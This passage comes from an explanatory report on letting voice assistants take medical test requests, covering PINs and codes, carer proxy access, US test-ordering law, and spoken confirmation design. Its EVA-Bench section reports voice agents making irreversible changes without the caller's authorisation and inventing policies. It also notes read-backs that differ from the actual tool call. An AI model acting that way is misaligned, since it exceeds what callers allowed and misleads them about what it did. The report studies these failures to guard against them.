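| Knowledge question | The speaker knows a fact about the patient | Remembering the answer | Families and carers, who often know it too |
| Code sent to a phone | The speaker can read messages on that phone | Fetching the phone and reading out digits | Patients with no phone or signal |
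| Approval in a phone app | Somebody with access to the app agreed | Fetching and unlocking the phone | People who approve out of habit |
| Button on the device | Somebody nearby meant to act | Reaching it | Shared rooms and patients who can't reach it |
| Worn sensor | The wearer spoke | Wearing and charging it | Anybody who borrows it |

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. NIST allows at most 100 wrong attempts in a row, so someone guessing a randomly chosen PIN would have a 1% chance of success before being locked out. With a random six-digit code, the chance falls to 0.01%. Overhearing is a bigger danger than guessing. An older How-To Geek guide notes that Alexa users have to say their purchase PIN aloud and that the Alexa app displays it in plain text. Google's assistant lets users enter the PIN on the screen if the device has one, and a clinic's phone line could let callers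 type theirs on the keypad.

A code that works only once is much safer to say aloud, because a listener can't use it again. NIST requires such codes to have at least six digits and expire within ten minutes, and it bars organisations from emailing them. It also advises against showing the code on a locked phone, where a teenager, for example, could read a parent's code. But a code doesn't protect a patient if a fraudulent caller persuades them to read it out.

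NIST no longer accepts app approval that only asks the user to compare two codes and tap "approve", because attackers had sent repeated requests until people approved one to make them stop. The user now has to enter a code from one device on the other. For instance, a voice assistant could speak a code that the patient types into the clinic's app, which ties the approval to that conversation.

For patients without a phone of their own, NIST advises organisations to let several people register the same family phone. It also accepts printed lists of single-use codes. A clinic could hand a patient the list at an appointment or post it, and the patient could use it with a landline or a smart speaker.

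Pressing a button is better evidence that someone meant to give a command than of who they are. Subirana and Levinson suggest having users press a button or swipe an identity card before giving a command, which they think may be essential where security matters. NIST also counts pushing a button as evidence that someone meant to approve something. It warns that a biometric doesn't always show this, because a phone's camera can capture its owner's face while they are doing something else. Voice recognition has the same weakness, since it can match the voice of a patient who is only complaining about needing a test.

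#### VAuth, an early worn device

*Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) describes VAuth, a motion sensor that fits into glasses, earbuds or a necklace. The sensor picks up the vibrations of the wearer's body as they speak, and software compares these with the sound reaching the assistant's microphone. The assistant carries out a command only if the two match. Because both signals come from the same moment, the wearer's voice doesn't have to match an old recording, so Feng and colleagues argue that sickness and tiredness don't matter.

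VAuth worked in several languages and while people jogged. In a test with 18 people, each speaking 30 commands, it recognised more than 97% of the wearer's commands, with a false positive rate below 0.1% and an average delay of 0.3 seconds. These figures are much better than HyVox's, but VAuth has an easier task. It establishes that the speech came from whoever is wearing the sensor and relies on the owner never lending it out, so a son wearing his father's glasses would pass.

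### The Secure Voice Channel

Subirana and Levinson propose the Secure Voice Channel, a login scheme for voice assistants that combines several of these proofs. In their sample conversation, a user called Alice greets the assistant, Huey, which addresses her by name and asks for the six-digit code it just sent to her mobile phone. She reads out the code and Huey logs her in.

Later Alice asks Huey to delete all her messages from 2019. Huey replies that this needs additional privileges and asks whether she wants to "elevate". When she says yes, it tells her to follow the instructions it has sent to her secure message account. The model for this is sudo, a Linux command that temporarily lets an ordinary user carry out actions from a pre-set list. Nobody can log in directly at the highest level, so a visitor who finds Alice's session open can't delete her messages without also having access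 to her secure message account.

This design is sensible for a medical request, but the extra proof should cover only a single order with its exact details, as the clinician's approval does. As Feng and colleagues observe, logging in to a voice assistant doesn't give the user exclusive control of it, because anybody in the room can speak next. If elevation opened a period of extra privileges, a relative could add a second test during it.

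Sudo keeps authorisation separate from identity. An administrator lists in advance which actions a user may carry out. If a voice assistant used a similar list, extra proof of identity wouldn't let a patient order a test that isn't on their list, but it would give the clinician more reason to trust the request.

The check is weakest when Alice doesn't have her phone. Huey asks who last received a voice message from her and on which day, and accepts the answer "Bob on Tuesday". This is better than asking for a mother's maiden name, because the answer keeps changing and doesn't appear in public records. But Bob knows the answer too, and Alice's partner may have heard her speak the message, quite possibly in the same room.

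The answer is also easy to guess. If Alice sends voice messages to five people and the last one went out within the past week, there are only 35 possible answers, compared with a million possible codes. Somebody who knows her habits would need far fewer attempts. Alice may not remember the answer, particularly if she is ill. Since anybody can claim to have left the phone upstairs, the login is only as secure as this question.

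NIST tells organisations not to prompt people to use security questions when they choose passwords. A clinic that kept such a question for patients without phones could limit that login to harmless tasks, such as checking when the next open session is, and ask for a printed code before accepting a request for a test.

### What Amazon, Google and Apple require

Amazon, Google and Apple use voice matching mostly for convenience and require another proof of identity for some sensitive actions. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* describes voice recognition as a way to provide "a personalized experience", such as a person's own calendar or music, although voice recognition can also limit who places orders.

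Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, last updated in September 2024, describes a stronger check that outside developers can use. In its example, a user books a five-dollar taxi ride, says "yes" to the price, and then gives a PIN. Alexa collects the PIN and returns only a result to the skill. At confidence level 400, Alexa has verified the speaker by both PIN and voice recognition, while lower levels rely on voice alone. Under NIST's standards, the voice recognition wouldn't count, and the example's four-digit PIN would be too short, because NIST requires at least eight characters even for a password used alongside another proof of identity.

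Developers can make the PIN mandatory or optional. If it is optional and the user hasn't turned it on, Amazon's sample code carries out the request anyway. That respects the user's choice when the request is for a taxi, but if a developer copied the code into a medical skill, patients could leave the PIN check off without realising it.

Alexa account owners choose how to protect voice purchases. They can require a four-digit code (Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*) or turn voice purchasing off (Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*). They can also accept orders only from recognised voices, but this limit does not cover digital purchases such as Kindle books (Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*). Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* recommends the same voice profiles and code to households with the newer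 Alexa+.

A clinic can't start taking orders through a consumer Alexa skill just by adding a PIN. HIPAA Journal's *Amazon Ends Support for Third Party HIPAA-Eligible Alexa Skills* (2022) reported that Amazon was removing outside developers' skills that handled health information protected by US privacy law. Amazon's *Requirements for Skills that are HIPAA-Eligible* is still online, though, and could easily mislead a developer.

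Google has stricter checks for home security devices than for payments. It requires a PIN to unlock doors and disarm alarms, and advises developers not to rely on a spoken "yes" for security devices. After too many wrong PINs, its standard message sends the user to the device's app. For payments through Google Assistant, a 2024 version of Google's *Set your payment & delivery info* lists Voice Match, the company's voice recognition, as an alternative to a password, fingerprint or face. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* mainly covers music, video and calendars. If a smart speaker doesn't recognise a guest's voice, it plays music from the account of the first person who set up Voice Match. This is harmless for music but would be an unsafe way to choose a medical record.

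Apple relies more on the phone. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*, its smart speaker can recognise up to six people and lets them send messages, make calls and check calendars. For some requests, it sends a notification to the user's iPhone and waits for them to authenticate there. Ritchie's *How to turn personal requests off on HomePod* describes a setting that requires this for "secure requests". If Siri fails to recognise somebody, they can state their name. This corrects an honest mistake, but a clinic should still require proof of identity.

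### Carers who speak for a patient

Suppose a daughter says, "Order Mum a COVID-19 test." Even perfect voice matching would identify the daughter, so a gate that required the patient's voice would block a reasonable request. If she uses her mother's PIN instead, the request may go through, but the log will record the mother as the speaker. Some patients can't use voice matching at all, for example after a stroke that has affected their speech.

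When a daughter orders a test for her parent, the software needs to record the patient and the speaker separately, as in order_test(patient = "M. Smith", requested_by = "A. Smith", test = "COVID-19"). It should take the requested_by name from the daughter's own login rather than let the language model fill it in. For PIN confirmation, Amazon similarly requires a skill with linked accounts to connect each account to a specific person instead of the household's shared account.

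The gate then checks for a record of delegated access, often called proxy access in patient portals. A useful record shows who gave the permission, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. It should also refer to the evidence, such as a form the patient signed or a court order appointing a guardian. Booking appointments, requesting tests and hearing results should be separate permissions, since a mother may want her daughter to help with bookings but not hear the result of an HIV test.

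FHIR, the common standard by which programs read from and write to health records, can record most of this. A "RelatedPerson" entry describes the carer and their relationship to the patient, and a "Consent" entry can record what the patient has agreed to. The order, a "ServiceRequest", can name the carer as the person who asked for it. The gate has to check for the consent as well as the relationship, because being listed as a daughter isn't permission.

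A person's permission to act for a patient can change. Parents commonly lose some access to a child's record during adolescence, at an age that depends on local law, and a patient who is able to decide can withdraw a carer's permission. If a clinician takes two days to approve a request, the software should check the permission again before sending the order.

Telling the patient about each request can expose misuse. Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* describes a similar notification, sent after the HomePod fulfils a personal request. The notice should go to contact details that the patient controls, because a message to the carer's phone would not alert the patient. If the patient can't read or understand the notices, a clinic could instead have staff review the carer's requests from time to time.

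## Who may order a medical test

Even with good proof that J. Smith is speaking, a gate must check whether J. Smith may order the test. In the United States, that depends on the state, the type of test, and sometimes the purpose or the date. Separate rules determine whether insurance will pay.

### Federal law defers to the states

US laboratories work under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* (2026), the government's online edition of the regulations as of 6 August 2026, defines an authorised person as someone whom state law allows to order tests, receive results, or both. CLIA contains no national list of who qualifies, so a company serving the whole country needs a separate set of rules for each state.

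The "or" in this definition matters because a state may let someone receive a test result without letting them order the test. Software should therefore store ordering a test and receiving its result as separate permissions.

Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code*, for example, lists who may order a medical test, including physicians, dentists, optometrists, physician assistants and advanced practice nurses. A genetic counsellor may also do so, but only with a referral that specifically allows them to order tests. A permission gate that checked only job titles would therefore wrongly approve or block some genetic counsellors' orders.

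CLIA's rule on test requests, 42 CFR 493.1241, requires a laboratory to have a written or electronic request from an authorised person. The laboratory may accept an oral request if it asks for written or electronic authorisation within 30 days. It must then keep either the authorisation or a record of its efforts to get it, so it can comply even if the doctor never sends the paperwork.

The exception for oral requests covers a doctor who telephones the laboratory, but it doesn't turn a patient's spoken request into an order. The sentence about oral requests doesn't repeat the words "authorized person", but the main requirement would be pointless if anybody could make one. A doctor who dictates an order to an EHR shouldn't need the exception, because the software produces an electronic request. Some states are stricter. Oregon State Public Health Division's *Ordering & Reporting Medical and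 Non-Medical Laboratory Tests* (2026) requires all laboratory orders to be written or electronic.

The federal rule also specifies what the request form must ask for, including the test, who is ordering it, and the patient's name or identifier, sex, and age or date of birth. If the laboratory copies a request into another system, it must make sure the copy is accurate. It has to keep requests and authorisations for at least two years, which sets a minimum retention period for part of the gate's log.

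These requirements apply only to "nonwaived" tests. Waived tests, including many rapid COVID-19 tests, are simple and have a low risk of error. CLIA exempts them from most of its rules, but state law may still require an order for them.

### Patients who order their own tests

In direct access testing, a patient orders a laboratory test without a clinician. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Top Considerations for Setting up Direct-to-Consumer Laboratory Testing Services* (2026), nearly all states permit some direct access testing, but the tests they allow vary widely.

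Arizona is one of the most permissive states. The Arizona Legislature's *Laboratory testing without health care provider's order* allows a person to get any test that a licensed laboratory offers directly to the public. The test report must state in bold type that the patient is responsible for arranging a consultation about the result. The laboratory can't bill an insurer, and a clinician who didn't request or authorise the test has no duty to act on the result.

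New York is much more restrictive. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 576-B* (2014) lets a patient request a test only if it has the same purpose as one that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved or cleared for sale without a prescription. The laboratory may give the result only to the person who requested it.

In Arizona, a gate could check the laboratory's list of tests sold directly to consumers. In New York, it would need the FDA's list of over-the-counter tests and a decision about whether two tests have the same purpose. Code can't easily make that decision, so a lawyer or laboratory director would have to approve a list in advance.

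Other states have their own short lists. Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) lets any person request certain tests. Goodwin lists these as tests for pregnancy, glucose, cholesterol, and hidden blood in stool, and any test with an FDA-approved over-the-counter kit. ASCP, the American Society for Clinical Pathology, notes that several states allow direct access only for waived tests.

The position statement *Direct-to-consumer laboratory testing* from ADLM, a professional society for laboratory medicine, supports letting people order their own tests. It also warns that patients may misread the results, since a normal result doesn't rule out disease in someone who feels unwell.

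#### A ready-made table, with a mistake in it

Wadsworth Center's *Authorized Ordering Source List June 2023* (2023), published by New York's health department, lists who may order tests on samples from the state and for what purpose. This is close to the table a permission gate needs. A judge may order tests for a legal proceeding, and a police officer may order alcohol and drug tests to support an arrest or investigation under the state's traffic law. Many of these permissions depend on the reason for the test, so a gate that records only the speaker's role and the test's name can't apply them.

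The entry for laypeople covers only the person being tested, who must have the capacity to consent to healthcare. That excludes a daughter who asks for a test for her mother, so a permission gate would need another legal basis for allowing her request.

The table also appears to contain a copying error. It limits midwives to tests "within the scope of practice of dentistry", although the accompanying link leads to the rules for midwifery. A person would notice this immediately, but a language model that turned the table into code might produce a gate that blocks midwives from ordering pregnancy tests. Somebody who knows the law should check the rules before they are put into use.

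#### Permission given in advance

Arizona law also provides for a standing approval, meaning permission given in advance for a defined class of actions. The text on FindLaw lets an authorised person direct a laboratory to test somebody at that individual's own request. The authorisation has to specify:

- who may request the tests and receive the results
- which types of test the laboratory may perform
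- how many tests that person may request
- when the authorisation begins and expires
- who gave it

A doctor could authorize tests in advance, for example by letting J. Smith request up to four COVID-19 tests between December and March. When J. Smith asks the assistant for one, the gate checks the name, the test, the date and the number of tests already used, then sends the order without contacting the doctor again. The laboratory reports the result to both J. Smith and the doctor. This arrangement suits a voice assistant well because the doctor has already made the medical decision and the software only has to check facts.

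### Contracted physicians

Many consumer testing companies avoid differences between state laws by having a physician order the test in the background, which Goodwin describes as the most common arrangement. About half the states bar companies that aren't medical practices from hiring physicians to provide medical services, including ordering tests. A company can instead work with a separate practice set up for this purpose or contract with a telehealth platform.

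Labcorp's *Enprovider Network Informed Consent* states that buyers who place an order agree to limited services from an outside provider network, which doesn't handle emergencies. Dirt Cheap Labs' *Lab Testing Consent* (2026) openly states that a licensed physician network authorises the order "to make this lawful", and that the buyer doesn't become the physician's patient or receive a medical evaluation.

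A voice assistant could use such a network too. When the patient asked for a test, the gate would send the request to the network and receive an authorisation. This may satisfy the legal requirement, but it does little to show whether the test makes clinical sense. One small company's form doesn't show how carefully other networks review their orders. Still, software should record whether an approval came from the patient's own doctor or a contracted one, because someone who later reads only "approved by physician" could assume that a doctor had considered the patient's case.

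### Lawful orders that Medicare won't pay for

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has its own ordering rule, 42 CFR 410.32. Under the July 2026 text in eCFR's *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests* (2026), a physician must order the test. That physician must be treating the patient for a specific medical problem, or consulting on it, and must use the result to manage that problem. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other professionals can also order tests if state law allows.

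Medicare considers a test "reasonable and necessary" only if the clinician who orders it is treating the patient and will use the result. It won't pay for other tests, so a 70-year-old in Arizona can lawfully order a blood test but has to pay for it. Medicare also wouldn't pay for a test ordered by a contracted physician who never sees the patient or uses the result.

There are a few exceptions. A physician qualified to interpret mammograms can order a diagnostic mammogram after finding something on a screening mammogram, and audiologists can perform certain hearing tests once a year without an order.

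Medicare also has rules about how orders are documented. Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, states in *Physician's Orders for Diagnostic Laboratory Tests* that the order form for a test paid under Medicare's laboratory fee schedule needs no signature. But the physician must document in the medical record that they intend the test to be done, and sign that entry. A gate that stored the approval only in its own database might satisfy the laboratory but still leave the patient or clinic with an unpaid bill.

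The gate should therefore check separately whether the order is lawful and who is likely to pay. If Medicare won't cover a test, the assistant should tell the patient the price before asking for confirmation. Goodwin notes that providers enrolled in Medicare should also consider giving these patients written notice that Medicare doesn't cover direct-to-consumer testing.

### How the rules changed for COVID-19 tests

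Early in the pandemic, many people needed a clinician's order to get tested. Health officials then began issuing public standing orders, in which one authorised person orders a test for everybody who meets stated conditions. North Carolina's health director issued one for the whole state in July 2020. In New York, the health commissioner or a designee can authorise public health testing, according to Wadsworth Center's *Direct Access Testing*. A later emergency regulation, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 10 § 360.4*, allowed the commissioner to let laboratories accept samples without an order, under an approved plan for reporting results to patients.

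Home tests removed the need for an order in many cases. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 home test sold without a prescription in December 2020, so American patients could already buy one without asking a clinician when Subirana and Levinson published their COVID-19 example in 2022. For a home kit, the assistant needs only the checks it would make for any purchase, such as confirming the price and address.

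But "Order me a COVID-19 test" can also mean a kit for taking a sample at home and posting it to a laboratory. The California Department of Public Health's *OTC CLIA Waived Self Collected Testing Overview* treats these kits as a separate category, and their results may go to an ordering clinician or directly to the patient. The assistant has to find out which kind of test the patient wants before it can apply the right rule.

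Even home testing has legal limits. LegalFix's *section 1241*, a copy of California's law, exempts people from the law's laboratory rules when they use over-the-counter kits on themselves, their minor children or their legal wards. It doesn't obviously cover a daughter who swabs her elderly mother.

Medicare also relaxed its ordering rule during the public health emergency, when it would cover one COVID-19 test without an order. The emergency ended in May 2023, but the exception was still in the regulation in July 2026. Software that found this text without checking whether an emergency was in force would tell patients that Medicare might pay for a test without an order.

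Whether a gate should allow an order can also change while the ordering law stays the same. New York's direct access law refers to tests that the FDA has "approved or cleared", but the early COVID-19 home tests had only emergency authorisation. The FDA cleared the first over-the-counter COVID-19 test in November 2023. From then on, New York's law seems to have let patients request a laboratory test for the same purpose themselves.

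Each rule in the gate should have a start date, an end date and a link to the law behind it. New York's 2023 table gives 9 April 2024 as the end date for pharmacists' authority to order COVID-19 and flu tests. When a rule reaches its end date, the gate should stop relying on it until someone has checked whether lawmakers extended it.

The federal rules may also change soon. *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (Epstein Becker Green, 2026) reports that federal agencies asked in July 2026 for comments on updating them. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, Sundling (2026) opposes broad deregulation and reports that ASCP expects a proposal to loosen the rules. New York amended its own laboratory rules on 2 September 2026. The summary from Wadsworth Center (2026) mainly covers permits and laboratory directors and mentions no change to who may order tests, but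 a clinic would have to read the amendment to be sure.

### X-rays and controlled drugs

For some actions, one authorised person's approval isn't enough, or a simple "approve" button isn't a valid signature.

In Great Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 divide responsibility for X-rays and CT scans because radiation can cause harm. A referrer requests the scan and supplies relevant medical information. A practitioner, often a radiologist or radiographer, decides whether the likely benefit outweighs the risk from radiation, a decision the regulations call justification. An operator carries out the scan and may also authorise it under written guidelines from the practitioner.

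The referrer must be a registered health professional whom the employer has entitled to make that kind of referral. A patient who asks a voice assistant for an X-ray can therefore only start a request. A GP's request is still only a referral, so the software needs another state between the GP's approval and the scan. It also needs to record the reason for the scan, because the practitioner relies on it. In the MEDIQA-OE competition, language models extracted reasons from consultations less accurately than any other detail, so the GP should check that field especially carefully.

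When a prescriber signs an electronic prescription for a controlled drug, such as an opioid, the US Drug Enforcement Administration requires two of three kinds of proof: something the prescriber knows, such as a password; a physical characteristic, such as a fingerprint; and a device the prescriber holds. An assistant or member of staff may fill in the prescription, but only the prescriber may sign it.

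Before signing, the prescriber must see the patient's name, the drug, the strength, the quantity and the directions. They can sign several prescriptions for one patient at once, but must first mark each one as ready. Changing any of the required details after signing cancels the prescription. A doctor could therefore dictate an opioid prescription to a voice assistant, but couldn't complete it by saying "yes, sign it".

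The table gives the usual position for each action, although state law and an employer's own policy can add conditions.

| Action | Who may authorise it | Form of the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a COVID-19 home kit | The buyer | An ordinary purchase |
| Laboratory test on direct sale in Arizona | The patient | The patient's own request to the laboratory |
| Laboratory test with an over-the-counter equivalent in New York | The patient, if able to consent | The patient's own request to the laboratory |
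| Other nonwaived laboratory test in the US | An authorised person under state law | A written or electronic request; where the state allows an oral one, the laboratory must seek written or electronic authorisation within 30 days |
| Repeat tests under an Arizona standing approval | An authorised person, in advance | An authorisation naming the patient, types of test, number and dates |
| Test under a public standing order | A health official with legal authority | One order covering everybody who meets its conditions |
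| Laboratory test paid for by Medicare | The treating practitioner | An order, plus signed intent in the medical record |
| X-ray in Great Britain | A practitioner, or an operator under the practitioner's guidelines, after a referral | A referral with medical information, then authorisation of the scan |
| Electronic prescription for a controlled drug in the US | The prescriber | A signature using two kinds of proof, after reviewing the details |

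## Asking the speaker to confirm

A spoken confirmation lets the patient correct mistakes before a request reaches a clinician or a laboratory. The confirmation's wording determines which mistakes the patient can notice.

### Four ways to confirm

Suppose Jo Smith tells a clinic's phone assistant, "I'd like a cholesterol test on the thirtieth," and the speech recogniser hears "thirteenth". The next step depends on how the assistant confirms the request.

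With implicit confirmation, the assistant says what it is doing and moves on: "Ordering a cholesterol test. Would you like a text reminder?" Jo says, "Yes, please," which answers only the reminder question. Even if the assistant had mentioned the date, Jo would have had to interrupt to correct it, and most of Skantze's users did not correct such errors. This style suits steps that software can easily undo, such as saving a draft.

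The assistant can ask an explicit yes-or-no question, such as "Do you want me to order a cholesterol test?", and wait for an answer. Jo says, "Yes." If the assistant had picked the wrong test or mistaken a remark for a request, Jo could have said no. But the question leaves out the date, so Jo's answer doesn't confirm it.

A read-back includes the details: "That's a cholesterol blood test for Jo Smith, at the Mill Road clinic, on Tuesday the thirteenth. Is that right?" Jo says, "No, Friday the thirtieth." The weekday makes the error easier to hear, because "Tuesday" and "Friday" sound less alike than "thirteenth" and "thirtieth". The assistant should also read back the corrected date, in case it misheard again.

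The assistant can also have Jo repeat a detail by asking, "Which day would you like? Please include the day of the week." Jo says, "Friday the thirtieth." The software compares this with the date it heard before, finds a mismatch and asks which is right. Jo can't complete this step by saying "yes" out of habit. If the recogniser misheard 5% of dates and its errors were independent, it would get both answers wrong only 0.25% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, though, and a recogniser that often mishears Jo's accent may well hear "thirteenth" twice.

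| Error | Implicit | Yes or no | Read-back | Supplying a detail again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient wasn't making a request | Only if the patient interrupts | Usually caught | Usually caught | Usually caught |
| Wrong test | Only if the patient interrupts | Caught if the question names the test | Usually caught | Caught if the patient repeats the test |
| Wrong date or place | Rarely caught | Missed unless the question includes it | Usually caught | Caught if the patient repeats that detail |
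| Wrong patient's record | Missed | Missed | Caught if the assistant gives the name | Caught if the patient gives a name and date of birth |
| Somebody else answered | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes caught |
| The patient may not order the test | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

For a medical test, the assistant can sensibly read the order back briefly and ask the patient to repeat one detail, such as their date of birth. The patient also has to understand what the assistant reads back. Clinicians often call a cholesterol test a "lipid panel", and a patient may agree to one without knowing what it is. The assistant should use the patient's own words and then add the clinical name.

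### Pausing before the change

In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) set out a useful rule about timing. They tested 12 voice systems on 213 simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare employer's human resources line and an IT help desk, running each call five times. A language model graded the conversations.

Under their grading rules, an agent can look things up freely. But if its instructions require confirmation, it must wait for the caller's agreement before making a change that is irreversible or costs money. An agent that finds a new flight and books it in the same turn breaks this rule, even if it summarises the booking afterwards. For Jo's test, the assistant could check the record and find a free appointment, but would then have to stop and wait for agreement before booking it.

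The grading is more lenient about read-backs. Skipping one is a minor fault if the caller has already stated the details and the agent enters exactly what the transcript contains. It is a serious fault if the transcript showed signs of mishearing, such as two versions of the same name. That is too lenient for a medical order, because a transcript can contain a clear but wrong "thirteenth" without any sign of mishearing.

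Bogavelli and colleagues found at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations, with rates ranging from 28% to 88% across systems. Common violations included making changes without the caller's explicit authorisation and inventing policies, but the researchers give no separate rate for skipped confirmations. The system with the lowest rate also failed to finish 36% of its calls properly, so it had fewer opportunities to break a rule.

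Pausing for confirmation helps only if the assistant then processes the answer. Several systems that chained a separate speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser went silent after short replies. In the worst case, about 16% of all calls ended in silence after the caller replied in under five words, starting with a word like "yes" or "no". This never happened with the three systems that process speech directly. A developer could have the assistant ask for a longer, more distinctive answer, such as "order the test", and check that the system responds to it.

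The assistant can also misread the details aloud. One system read only nine digits of a ten-digit medical provider number. A misreading may lead the patient to "correct" something that was already right. It is more dangerous when the read-back is right but the request is wrong. For example, a model may say "the thirtieth" but put "the thirteenth" in its tool call. The software can reduce this risk by generating the read-back from the saved request and sending that same request once the patient agrees.

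### How listeners respond

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues gave 54 adults an hour with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. In one scenario, participants had to choose a headache remedy for someone with asthma and a nut allergy who had been prescribed a blood thinner. They asked questions in their own words until they chose an action or gave up. An internist and a pharmacist then rated the worst harm that each action could cause.

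Participants completed 168 of 394 tasks (43%). Of the actions they chose, 49 (29%) could have caused some harm and 27 (16%) could have caused a death. The researchers wrote the medication and emergency scenarios so that a wrong choice would be dangerous, so these rates don't apply to ordinary health questions. Language models have also largely replaced the software they tested, so the study is out of date as a measure of what assistants know.

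Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 harmful cases. In seven, the participant asked a complete question and acted on a partial answer. In four, the assistant failed at first and the participant left out important context when trying again, so an assistant that asks a patient to repeat something should keep the details it has already collected. In one, the answer was correct but too long to follow by ear. This is a reason to keep read-backs short, though it is only one case.

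*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) tested whether repeating the question back makes people safer. Each of 32 participants read four medication questions aloud to a simulated assistant controlled by a researcher. The assistant paraphrased each question, either correctly or with mistakes that Siri had made in an earlier study, and then always gave harmful advice. One incorrect paraphrase turned the names of a blood pressure drug and an antacid into "opal Anderson". In half the trials, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

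| What participants said they would do | Correct paraphrase, 64 trials | Garbled paraphrase, 64 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 33 (52%) | 21 (33%) |
| Look for more information | 17 (27%) | 26 (41%) |

People were more cautious after hearing garbled paraphrases, but a third of the time they still intended to follow the advice. A patient might similarly hear a mistake in a read-back and let the order go ahead. Correct paraphrases made harmful advice more convincing. "The trust comes right there," one participant said. A patient who hears a perfect read-back may assume that the test is medically sensible, so the assistant should add that a clinician still has to review the order.

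The evidence that the paraphrase affects whether people follow advice is fairly weak. Bickmore and colleagues report a P value of .04, but their test statistic of 3.1 would normally give about .08. Participants also read from a script and only said what they would do.

The disclaimer had a clearer effect. Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 trials with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of 64 without it (6%). In interviews, some found it reassuring, while others called it obvious or said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. Bickmore and colleagues therefore recommend always paraphrasing the question but reserving warnings for medical advice that somebody might act on.

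### Eight seconds to say "I approve"

Amazon calls the spoken "I approve" in its taxi example voice-forward consent. It covers data sharing, not medical orders, but the problems are similar.

Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, argue that it undermines informed consent in four ways:

- The eight-second limit puts users under pressure, and refusing will probably end a conversation in which they have already invested time.
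- The sample request takes about twenty seconds to deliver, yet it doesn't identify the developer or make clear whether the permission covers one person or the whole account.
- Users can give permission by voice but can't withdraw it by voice.
- Because Amazon and the skill share a voice, a dishonest skill could imitate the entire consent process.

They propose removing the time limit, letting users withdraw consent by voice, and using cards on a screen or in the app for information that doesn't fit into speech. They also suggest making Amazon's speech distinguishable from a skill's. Using a different voice for each could do this, but people might then think they were talking to two assistants.

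In their 2023 study, Seymour and colleagues asked eight experts on privacy, security and regulation to rate 41 possible requirements for relevance, practicality and usability. The experts then saw one another's anonymous comments on the disputed requirements and could revise their ratings. Seven requirements received very high ratings in the first round. Under these requirements, spoken consent should require a clear affirmative statement, sound distinct from the skill, explain how to withdraw, and disclose whether the data will be used for tracking. Platforms should provide voice commands for withdrawing consent, make each skill provide a privacy policy, and check regularly that the links to these policies work.

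The experts disagreed about how much else to include. Most of a privacy policy is relevant, but people don't want to listen to all of it.

Seymour and colleagues made six recommendations of their own:

1. Ask for consent only when consent is the legal basis for collecting the data.
2. Tell users at the start if a service can't work without their data.
3. Reduce the number of questions, for example with defaults based on social norms.
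4. Give trusted third parties more scope to consent on a user's behalf.
5. Provide voice commands for withdrawing consent.
6. Hold platforms accountable for the skills they host.

The second recommendation applies directly to medical tests. If a clinician can't assess a request without opening the patient's record, the assistant should explain this rather than ask for permission, which would imply that the patient could refuse and still get the test. The study involved few experts, none of them a practising lawyer, and assumed European data protection law. It didn't test the proposals with users.

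Amazon doesn't seem to have adopted the main proposals. Its *Use Voice-Forward Consent in Your Alexa Skill*, updated in May 2024, still describes an eight-second limit for users to respond and no spoken way to withdraw consent. Amazon's *Deprecated Features*, updated in July 2026, doesn't list voice-forward consent, so the feature is presumably still available. For some data, such as a full name, Alexa also sends a one-time password to the user's phone. In Amazon's 2022 *Tutorial*, the user then says the password aloud.

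If the user doesn't answer, Alexa reports that it has no permission, and the sample skill directs the user to the Alexa app. A clinic should also treat silence as a refusal. But once somebody says "I approve", Amazon saves the permission and doesn't ask again. This is convenient for sharing a phone number but wrong for medical tests, because agreeing to one blood test doesn't mean agreeing to the next.

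Eight seconds is also short for a patient who is ill, speaks slowly or needs to find a diary. If the software has saved the request, the patient doesn't have to answer before the microphone closes. The assistant can say, "I'll keep this until tomorrow evening. When you're ready, you can call back or use the link I'm texting you."

### Moving the question to a screen

Amazon's *About Ticketing with Alexa+* says that customers who book event tickets by voice on a device with a screen can review details such as the date, venue and seats before they confirm. The ticket company then emails them the booking. Customers may notice a mistake in the email, but it arrives too late to count as agreement under Bogavelli and colleagues' rule.

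For Jo's test, the clinic could send a link to a page like this:

> Cholesterol blood test for Jo Smith
> Friday 30 April, 8.30 a.m., Mill Road clinic
> Price to you: $0
> A clinician must approve this request.
> Confirm – Change – Cancel

If the speaker changes the date, the confirmation page should show the new details before accepting a confirmation. The text message should include only a notice that the speaker has a request to check, since other people may see it on a locked phone. Showing the details on a screen also avoids having the name of a sensitive test read aloud in a shared room.

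Some patients won't open the link, so the clinic should send a reminder before the request expires. Others have no suitable phone. If an Alexa+ customer tries to link an account by voice but has no phone number on file, Amazon sends them to the Alexa app, which doesn't help someone without a smartphone. A clinic needs to let these patients confirm by voice or with a member of staff. It could use screens only for requests that involve a price, several details or a sensitive test, and handle simpler ones by voice.

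### While a request awaits approval

After Jo confirms, the assistant has to make clear that it hasn't ordered the test yet: "I've sent your request to the clinic. I haven't ordered the test yet, because a clinician has to approve it. We'll text you by five o'clock tomorrow. If you don't hear from us, call this number and ask for reception."

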